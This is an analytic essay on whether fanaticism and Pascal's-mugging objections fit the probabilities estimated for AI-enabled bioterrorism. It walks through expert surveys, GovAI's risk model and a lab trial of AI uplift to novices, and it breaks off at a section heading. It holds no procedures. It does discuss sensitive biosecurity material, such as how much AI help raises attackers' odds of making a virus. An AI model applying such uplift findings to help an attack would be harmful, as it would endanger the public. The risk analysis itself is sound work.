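# Whether fanaticism objections apply at the probabilities claimed for AI-enabled bioterrorism

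## Expected value, fanaticism and the three probabilities at issue

AI-enabled bioterrorism is the deliberate use of disease to kill or terrorise by people who get some of the help they need from an AI system. Most forecasters think a large attack is unlikely in any given year. An attack could kill anywhere from a handful of people to, in the worst scenarios, everyone. Decision theorists have long argued about how to handle a low probability of a huge loss. The fanaticism objection, which recurs in that debate, holds that a tiny probability of an enormous loss should not dictate a decision. Whether the objection applies here depends on how small the probabilities are and on which event they refer to. People on both sides often don't specify the event.

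### Expected value and the mugger

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 200 lives. A ministry that maximises expected value picks the second, knowing that it will probably save nobody. Most people can accept that, especially if the ministry funds many such programmes and some of them succeed.

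Maximizing expected value becomes troubling when the probability of success shrinks but the benefit grows by a larger factor. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares saving a thousand lives for sure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, when they could have saved a thousand people.

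The best-known case of this sort is Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) developed the case into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses, which is sensible because the probability he assigns to the mugger keeping his promise falls as the promised amount rises.

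The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers happy life instead of money, in any finite amount. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers, and will use them to keep any promise however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>-16</sup>). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain about 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in this calculation is finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for belief in God that relies on an eternal reward. Pascal loses his wallet because he has assigned a single probability to promises of every size, so the probability no longer falls as the prize grows.

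Fanaticism is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the stakes are high enough. Anti-fanaticism is the view that probabilities below a certain size deserve only limited weight, however high the stakes. Each view has a version for gains and a version for losses. Bioterrorism falls under losses, because society accepts a sure loss (such as a delayed product or slower, more expensive research) to avoid a small chance of something terrible. Many people who would dismiss Pascal's mugger find this version less absurd. Both views also cover small *differences* in probability, which matters in practice because almost no policy eliminates a risk entirely.

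Neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism sets a numerical threshold. A fanatic need not think that any particular catastrophe is bad enough to justify a given sacrifice, and an anti-fanatic can consistently spend heavily on a 1-in-1,000 risk. They disagree about how to treat the Pascalian range, meaning probabilities so small that many people doubt expected-value reasoning should govern choices about them. People also disagree about where that range begins, and philosophers have proposed several competing rules for discounting what falls inside it. Expected-value reasoning leads to fanaticism only if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, so one way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much any outcome can count, but a cap has awkward consequences of its own. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism outweigh the benefits, though they call the research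 on the question embryonic.

### Who calls the worry Pascalian

Arguments about AI often draw a comparison with Pascal. In a 2021 interview, the science writer Tom Chivers called AI a plausible existential risk, "but it feels as if I'm in Pascal's mugging". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that if extinction counts as an unfathomably large loss, then preventing it becomes everyone's top priority all the time, which they find "reminiscent of Pascal's wager".

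Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk, and they describe the published figures as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They do not claim that the risk is tiny, and they accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic policy implications for anyone who believed that figure. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the quality of the evidence, and they cite fanaticism as a reason why bad evidence is dangerous.

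The usual reply to the comparison with Pascal's wager is that the probabilities are far too large. The blogger Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people working on AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within a decade and heard answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%. Nobody gave a probability like one in a sextillion and then argued that the size of the future made it important. Brennan's own guess is nearer 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair, and Brennan says that this "isn't a Pascalian number either".

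Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, proposes one in a million as a very conservative threshold above which probabilities aren't Pascalian. His reason is that people routinely guard against risks between one in a thousand and one in a million and consider this ordinary prudence. He leaves open how to treat smaller probabilities, though one in ten billion strikes him as reasonably Pascalian.

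Whether a probability is Pascalian may not depend only on its size. In a comment on Lewis's essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance can be respectable if it comes from a good statistical model, as it might for asteroid impacts. He considers probabilities Pascalian when they "lack robust epistemic support" and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis answered that it is better to lower an estimate to reflect weak evidence, by a factor of ten or a thousand if need be, and then take the lower number at face value. Lewis's approach has the practical advantage of separating two complaints that the word "Pascalian" combines, that an estimate is poorly supported and that a probability is too small to guide decisions. Someone who thinks a 1% estimate is baseless should say what the estimate ought to be. If the answer is 0.01%, the dispute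 so far is about evidence rather than fanaticism.

Nearly all of this is about AI and human extinction. Critics seldom make the fanaticism charge against AI-enabled bioterrorism specifically, and biology usually comes up only in passing. Lewis lists pandemics alongside AI and nuclear weapons. Brennan mentions bioengineering as one of the few other fields whose own engineers say their technology might kill everyone.

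Sceptics about AI and bioweapons mostly argue on grounds other than fanaticism. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubts that an angry loner with a high-school education could turn information from an AI system into a working weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the danger depends on which kinds of people the tools help most. Both claims are about how likely an attack is, so neither requires a special rule for small probabilities, and even a strict expected-value maximiser could accept both.

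*Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad 2025) comes closer to joining the two debates. Thorstad, a philosopher, holds that claims of large near-term existential risks from AI and biology start out implausible, and that their proponents have offered too little evidence to change that. He objects when defenders respond that a probability of just 1% would be enough to make their case, and he wants arguments instead of "manufactured probabilities". Chappell, one of his targets, replied that his 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, not to serve as evidence. That seems a fair reading of Chappell, but it doesn't help establish whether the probability of a biological catastrophe is 1% or a thousand times smaller.

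### Three different probabilities

One mugging in the literature involves an engineered plague, and it shows where the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will end humanity. He says the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so humanity will survive if the descendant buys him a pint.

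Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the pint stops it. The probability that the plague is real and the pint stops it is therefore one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint has an expected value of ten lives, so he buys it.

If the security services confirmed the plot and the probability of the plague rose from one in a billion to 10%, Brennan's reply would be correct about the plague, since 10% is an ordinary probability. But the pint would still have only a one-in-ten-million chance of mattering.

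A dispute about bioterrorism can go wrong in the same way, because it involves at least three probabilities. The event probability is the chance that a catastrophe of a stated size happens in a stated period. The AI increment is the amount that AI systems add to that chance. The difference-making probability is the chance that a particular decision prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

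These three probabilities can be far apart. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% with AI. The event probability is then 1.0% and the AI increment is 0.85 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard would remove a tenth of the increment if every large developer adopted it. Its adoption would then have about a one in 1,200 chance of preventing an epidemic in a given year. Suppose too that one analyst's work raises the chance of adoption by 0.1 percentage points. Her difference-making probability is about one in 1.2 million a year, roughly 12,000 times smaller than the event probability. A critic who calls her career choice Pascalian and a defender who calls the risk ordinary may agree on all the facts, because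 the critic is using the difference-making probability and the defender is using the event probability.

A government deciding how many vaccines to stockpile cares about the event probability, since a stockpile helps regardless of who started the epidemic or what tools they used. A restriction on AI systems can reduce that probability by at most the increment, because it cannot remove a danger that would exist without AI. When a person or institution makes a choice, the difference-making probability is what they get in return for whatever they give up, and some argue that the fanaticism objection concerns only this probability.

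A commenter on Brennan's essay who works in AI safety made roughly that argument, saying that extinction may be a serious possibility while a typical person's influence on it is "vanishingly small". Greaves and MacAskill similarly concede that the probabilities may be problematically small for a single donor, though not for society as a whole.

### Period and severity

These probabilities are hard to interpret without knowing the period they cover. If the chance of an event is a constant *a* per year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one event is about 20% over 75 years (roughly a human lifetime), 3% over ten years, one in 120,000 over a day, and one in three million over an hour.

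The same hazard can therefore fall above or below Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold, depending on the period over which the risk is counted. Lewis noted that failing to look both ways before crossing a road adds very little risk on any one occasion but a good deal over a lifetime. He suggested that a risk escapes the Pascalian label if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". This test is rather generous, since almost any risk can qualify if the period is long enough. A natural constraint is to use the period that the decision covers, such as ten years of risk for a rule expected to last ten years. The constant rate is also a simplification, because AI systems are changing quickly and nobody has good grounds for assuming that the yearly risk in 2100 will match today's.

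Mixing up periods can also inflate the value of prevention. The first mistake Thorstad (2023) identifies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* is focusing on cumulative risk rather than risk per period. Averting a catastrophe this century leaves the dangers of later centuries in place. Balfour's Pascal uses this argument to try to avoid paying. He estimates a 99% chance that humanity will die out early from some other cause, which cuts the expected value of the pint from ten lives to a tenth of a life. He pays because a tenth of a life is still worth more than a pint.

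A probability estimate also needs to state the severity of the event. A limited-casualty scenario is an attack or epidemic that does not threaten human survival, even if it kills millions. An extinction-level scenario is a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports estimates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for extinction from a biological catastrophe within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is between one in a million and one in 10,000 per year. GovAI's figure of 1.0% a year for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is at least a hundred times higher, though the ratio is only rough because the two figures cover different sets of causes. Someone who quotes "the risk of AI bioterrorism" without a death toll could mean either scenario.

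The stakes also differ in kind. A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 3,000 expected deaths a year, and we can calculate this without taking a view on future generations. With extinction, most of the value at stake lies in people who do not exist yet. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the expected number of future people, 10<sup>14</sup>, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

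A commenter on Brennan's essay pointed out that many critics see the Pascalian step in the claim about the size of the future. They can grant a 10% chance of extinction, but they doubt that the future would otherwise hold septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction soon makes such a future even less likely. This is a serious objection to arguments that rely on the far future, but it doesn't change the estimate of 3,000 expected deaths a year.

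## What surveys and models estimate for AI-enabled epidemics

The 0.3% annual chance behind those 3,000 deaths was the median answer in the largest survey of experts on the subject, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) GovAI's report of the same year instead uses a model that combines smaller estimates into a probability. The estimates from the survey respondents, the model and its reviewers put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 0.1% to 0.3% if AI gives attackers little help, and at roughly 1% if it gives them a lot.

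### The expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", generalists invited for their success in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news story carried by WISH Pittsburgh. The main question was how likely humans are to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

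The respondents then made new forecasts under 13 different assumptions about what AI systems would be able to do by early 2026. One was that an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Under that assumption, the median expert's forecast rose fivefold, to 1.5%. Some of the other assumptions raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

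That agreement is mildly reassuring. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that some well-calibrated generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates. But the paper leaves open whether generalists can judge how much an AI capability would really help with, for example, one step of a cyberattack. The survey required the same kind of judgement about biology.

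The survey question is broader than bioterrorism, since a leak from a research laboratory or an attack by a state would also count. For anyone who accepts the median, 0.3% is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a terrorist epidemic of that size.

The 0.3% figure is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes whatever the experts expected AI to contribute by 2028. They can't have expected much. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk given a strong test result at 1.5%, must think the strong result has at most a 20% chance of happening, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This fits the answers on timing, since most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The difference between the two medians, 1.2 percentage points, is a fair but perhaps slightly low estimate of how much risk these experts thought AI that capable would add.

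In fact, AI matched the virologists within months. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model performed as well as the top team. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition by performing well on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the forecast for 2028 is now 1.5%, because the condition was met about a year before the date in the question. But respondents probably treated the test as a sign of how much practical help AI would give by 2028, and a system can pass it early without everything they associated with passing it also arriving early. In a 2026 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 forecasts after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

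The medians also conceal a lot of disagreement. The institute's chart of the capability scenarios shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how far apart the experts were. Other answers from the same survey, which GovAI used, show the disagreement more clearly. Respondents' estimates of how often a science graduate would seriously try to start an epidemic ranged from under 0.01 to 100 per million people per year, a more than ten-thousandfold difference. GovAI suspects that some of those who gave the highest estimates misread the question. Both experts and superforecasters split into two camps on whether anyone already has a virus design that could cause an epidemic.

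Experts forecast a lower risk with safeguards in place. The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The institute then added two kinds of safeguard. Governments would require developers of the most capable models to keep them proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and companies that sell synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the forecast fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the rise above 0.3%. If the experts are right, these policies have a 0.85% chance each year of preventing an epidemic. But putting them in place would take many companies and several governments.

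### GovAI's model

Luca Righetti's GovAI model estimates the risk of attacks that cause outbreaks killing more than 10,000 people within three years. It covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Its death threshold is lower than the survey's, so it includes some epidemics that the survey would not count, but it excludes those caused by states, larger groups or accidents. Righetti suspects that excluding accidents partly explains why his baseline of 0.15% a year is half the survey's.

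The model multiplies six numbers. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and other adults.

Righetti uses US degree statistics to estimate that about 150,000 biology PhDs worldwide have relevant training and enough money to make an attempt. He puts the number of science graduates at 20 million and other people at 200 million. These are the firmest figures in the model, but the 90% range for PhDs still runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

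**Skill** here means the chance that someone could make a known virus in a proper laboratory without police interference. GovAI's central values are 20% for PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage.

Based on past terrorist plots and the survey, Righetti assumes that about half of those still trying give up each time the effort doubles in length, so only 8% of people who try for a month would still be trying after a year. The survey answers imply that 85% of the successes among science graduates would come from people who keep trying for at least six months. An AI system that saves a determined person a few weeks would therefore change little. To raise the number of successes by much, it would have to bring success within reach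 of people who give up after three to six months.

Someone with the skill might still fail because a supplier refuses an order, the police find out, or they are careless. The GovAI report's calculations assume that 65% of PhDs and 26% of the rest get through, although its summary tables label these figures as the share who "would still be caught". Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to acquire a biological weapon, 10 (21%) succeeded. Righetti adjusts upwards from figures like this, reasoning that people who can master the laboratory work are probably more competent in other ways.

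However, his text puts the adjusted figure for novices at 50%, which doesn't match the 26% in his detailed table or the 33% in his summary. Using 50% would make little difference to the baseline but would nearly double the result in the scenario with capable AI.

**Intent.** Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers by spreading a disease. GovAI assumes that each year 0.3 in every million PhDs, 0.03 in every million science graduates and 0.01 in every million other people would put at least a month of work into it. For comparison, the historical record suggests that about 0.01 people per million per year pursued biological weapons and might have chosen an epidemic if they could. Americans have plotted to assassinate their president at a rate of about 0.1 per million. GovAI's central values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and Righetti expects this uncertainty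 to be harder to reduce than most of the others.

GovAI estimates a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, with a 90% range of 10% to 40%. The estimate is based on three rougher guesses whose product is 16%. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive.

If an epidemic occurs, the model's average is 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. These figures are based on the history of natural epidemics because nobody has yet deliberately caused one on this scale.

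Righetti then considers a future in which AI systems pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI. In the second, AI helps science graduates write attack plans that a panel appointed by the US national security community rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes no new safeguards in response. The table gives the central values from GovAI, with an arrow wherever the AI scenario changes one. The bottom row gives the product of the values in each column.

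| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release per year | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

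The bottom row adds up to 0.77% a year before AI and about 5.6% after. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15% before AI and 1.1% after. GovAI's published results are almost the same, rising from 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%).

Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for about three-fifths of the risk. The number of people who could carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic grows only sevenfold because the people who gain the ability are less inclined to try.

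Part of the rise comes from Righetti's assumption that intent doubles among everyone without a PhD, because more people will attempt something once it looks achievable. No test of an AI system could confirm this. If intent stayed the same, the probability in the AI scenario would be about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase from AI. It isn't an unreasonable guess, but three of the model's reviewers considered making the same assumption and decided against it, one of them calling it too speculative.

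A further scenario adds AI, or another technology, that helps to find new and more dangerous viruses. GovAI's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic is not much higher in this case, at 1.3%, but its estimate of the average death toll quadruples to 10 million.

### Median deaths and mean deaths

A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but GovAI's headline baseline is 2,000. The figures differ because the 2.5 million is a mean and the 2,000 is a median. The report doesn't explain this directly, but it follows from the tables and charts.

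The median is the middle value in a sorted list, while the mean is the total divided by the number of items. If nine epidemics kill 1 million people each and a tenth kills 16 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is 2.5 million. A few very large cases raise the mean without changing the median.

GovAI models epidemic deaths with a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The median is the geometric midpoint of the 90% range, so a range of 0.1 million to 10 million deaths gives a median of √(0.1 × 10) = 1 million. The mean is larger by a factor of e<sup>σ²/2</sup>, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of deaths. A 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so σ = ln(10/0.1) ÷ 3.29 = 1.40, and the factor is about 2.7. The mean is therefore about 2.7 million deaths, close to the figure in GovAI's report.

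The estimate of 2,000 annual deaths is the median result of a simulation that draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. Multiplying the medians of lognormal quantities gives the median of their product, so the figure to compare with 2,000 is the median probability times the median death toll, or 0.15% × 1 million = 1,500. The two are reasonably close, given the rounding and the fact that not every input is exactly lognormal. The 3,750 comes from multiplying a median probability by a mean death toll, which gives neither the median nor the mean.

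The 90% range for baseline deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year. A lognormal distribution with that spread has a mean about four times its median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. For the AI scenario, GovAI gives a median of 14,000 and a range of 1,200 to 305,000, which implies a mean of nearly 60,000.

Expected value is a mean, so someone who accepted the model and wanted to maximise expected value would use the larger figures, even though GovAI calls its 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths". The AI increment would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

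The probabilities need the same correction. Someone unsure whether the yearly chance is 0.02% or 1.4% should use the average of the possible values, weighted by plausibility. For GovAI's ranges, that average is about 0.35% a year at baseline and 2.6% with AI, both more than double the headline figures.

These means depend heavily on the top end of each range, especially on rare epidemics far deadlier than the typical one. People who don't want unlikely extremes to dominate the calculation have a reason to prefer the medians. For deaths, the mean and median differ by about a factor of four, which is large for a budget but small compared with the factor of a thousand or more between the headline probabilities and one in a million.

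### Putting a price on the increment

GovAI also converts the extra deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government is willing to spend per expected death avoided in its cost-benefit analyses. Righetti uses $8.75 million, a US government figure adjusted for inflation. At that value, 12,000 extra deaths a year amount to a loss of $105 billion a year, which he rounds to $100 billion. The scenario with new viruses adds 50,000 deaths to the baseline, a loss valued at about $440 billion.

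The choice of a price per death is both moral and economic. Most victims of a global epidemic would live outside the United States, and Righetti lists other published methods that give between $1.3 million and $3 million per death. At those prices the increment is worth $16 billion to $36 billion a year. The estimate could also be higher, because the headline figure leaves out economic damage, which Righetti puts at a further $0.57 million per death, and uses the median number of deaths. With the mean, the increment is more than $400 billion even at $8.75 million per death.

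The survey allows a cruder check. Even if every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, worth about $10 billion at the US price.

A finance ministry could compare any of these sums with the cost of a safeguard, and GovAI treats them that way. Righetti describes the baseline risk as much smaller than other public health priorities, and says the risk with capable AI calls for "action, but not overreaction". He favours targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

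### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid them for their time. They gave a range for every input, saw what those inputs implied, and could then override the result with an overall judgement of their own. He chose the experts partly because their published views differed. One of them, Kathleen Vogel, had written a book on biological threats with the title *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*

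According to GovAI, their combined medians were a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic, rising to 0.6% with AI, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. Their estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. That increase of 6,000 deaths is half of Righetti's figure and comes to about $50 billion at the same price per death.

Considered separately, the experts were a little more worried about the baseline risk and expected AI to make less difference. Their median probability rose from 0.2% without AI to 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. One reviewer wrote that they didn't see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought AI might affect biological threats even more than other people assume.

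This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft, including his numbers and reasons, before giving their own. The survey respondents had not, and GovAI finds that their answers to the most comparable questions, which rise from 0.3% to about 2%, are somewhat higher than the model's. The reviewers also differed so much that, on several inputs, one person's entire 90% range lay outside another's. The uncertainty grew at each stage of the calculation, from a factor of about ten for the number of people to a factor of about a thousand for deaths.

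### Lower estimates

Much lower figures tend to measure something else. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) estimate 17.5 expected casualties a year from anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person. They scored the answers of a small open model with weakened safety training and estimated that someone who followed them would have a 1.18% chance of success. Past anthrax incidents caused about 50 casualties on average, so the expected toll is 0.58 casualties per attempt. They assumed 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017.

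This death toll is far smaller than GovAI's because the attacks are small, but the probability behind it is much higher. Thirty attempts a year, each with a 1.18% chance of success, would produce a successful attack about every three years. Kim and Potluri describe the result as only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it may be less accurate than that, since two annotators with doctoral-level training put the chance of success at 16.5%, fourteen times higher.

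Sceptics more often argue without giving a probability. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and found it immature and often speculative. This is a reason to distrust high estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament both thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament's questions weren't about AI-enabled attacks, so the ranking mostly shows that the forecasters were more worried about other risks.

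Some 2026 work also avoids numbers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that AI-assisted planning will increase both how often terrorists attempt catastrophic attacks and how often they succeed. They stress that "likely" describes their confidence in the direction of the change, not its size. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that nobody has yet published a set of expert estimates for biology that covers every stage of an attack, starts from an explicit baseline and has been checked across AI companies.

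We have no sceptic's estimate, but even the low ends of GovAI's ranges don't put the probability in the Pascalian range. Setting every input in GovAI's baseline to the bottom of its 90% range means assuming fewer people, with less skill and less desire to attack, who are more likely to be caught and less likely to start an epidemic if they aren't. The probability then falls to about three in a million a year, which is still above the one-in-a-million threshold that Lewis proposed, and the inputs are unlikely to all be that low at once. A sceptic who thinks the probability is lower has to reject the ranges themselves, for instance by arguing that almost nobody with the necessary skill would ever want to attack.

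A sceptic would do better to dispute the increment. If AI gives attackers no help, the increment is zero, whatever the baseline. But the help would have to be extremely small for the increment to count as Pascalian. On GovAI's baseline, AI adds one in a million a year if it raises the risk by one part in 1,500. If AI makes an epidemic just 1% more likely than it would otherwise have been, the increment is fifteen times the one-in-a-million threshold.

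The estimates below all cover a single year, and the last column divides each probability by one in a million. The increments are differences between medians, so they are approximate.

| Source and case | Estimate | Period | Severity and cause | AI-specific? | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | 0.3% | 2028 | Over 100,000 deaths; any human cause, including accidents | No | 3,000 |
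| Same, if AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.5% | 2028 | Same | Partly: total risk given an AI capability | 15,000 |
| Same, increment | 1.2 points | 2028 | Same | Yes | 12,000 |
| Same, if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 2028 | Same | Partly | 12,500 |
| Same, with safeguards added | 0.4% | 2028 | Same | Partly | 4,000 |
| GovAI, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | One year | Over 10,000 deaths; deliberate, one to five people | No | 1,500 |
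| Same, with capable AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | One year | Same | Partly | 10,000 |
| Same, increment | 0.85 points | One year | Same | Yes | 8,500 |
| Same, with AI that also helps find new viruses | 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) | One year | Same, with a higher average death toll | Partly | 13,000 |
| GovAI's reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | One year | Over 10,000 deaths; deliberate, one to five people | No | 1,000 |
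| Same, with capable AI | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | One year | Same | Partly | 6,000 |
| Same, increment | 0.5 points | One year | Same | Yes | 5,000 |
| Kim and Potluri, anthrax | 17.5 expected casualties | One year, US | About 50 casualties per successful attack; no epidemic | Yes, for one small model | Gives casualties, not a probability |

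## How much evidence stands behind the estimates

These figures are thousands of times larger than one in a million, but a reader may still doubt them. There have been no AI-enabled epidemics from which to calculate a rate, and GovAI's estimate is the product of six numbers, so it is only as reliable as they are.

Lewis's approach separates two complaints, and both apply to Pascal's mugger. The mugger is very unlikely to keep his promise, and nothing supports the particular probability that Pascal gives it. With so little evidence, Pascal could equally imagine a second stranger who rewards people for refusing. Only the first complaint applies to a lottery jackpot, because the chance of winning is perhaps one in 300 million but anyone can calculate it from the rules of the draw. If a stranger says that a horse has a one-in-three chance of winning, only the second applies, since that probability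 isn't low but nothing supports it.

The estimated probabilities of AI-enabled epidemics are much higher than the mugger's, but like the tip about the horse, they may rest on little evidence. Some of GovAI's inputs, such as the number of potential attackers, have a factual basis. The input that AI changes most is skill, and until recently the evidence on skill came mainly from written tests.

### A trial in a real laboratory

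The best evidence on skill is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Righetti, who built the GovAI model, was one of the trial's two senior authors.

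The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together imitate producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have missed a larger effect. It produced only nine successes, far fewer than its designers had planned for when they assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

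Other results slightly favor AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having mildly hindered participants, made no difference, or more than doubled their success rate.

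The trial is more informative about absolute gains. GovAI's scenario with capable AI assumes a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates. In the Active Site trial, the AI group did 1.4 points worse, with a standard 95% interval from about ten points worse to seven points better. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not provide the gain GovAI assumes. The comparison is loose because GovAI's scenario involves a longer test, with graduates instead of students.

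A real attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine them into a single project. But the participants were more constrained than an attacker in other ways. They had four hours of training in using AI, could not work on the problem outside their sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas GovAI expects most successful science graduates to need at least six months. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now about a year and a half old.

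### What the result did to the forecasts

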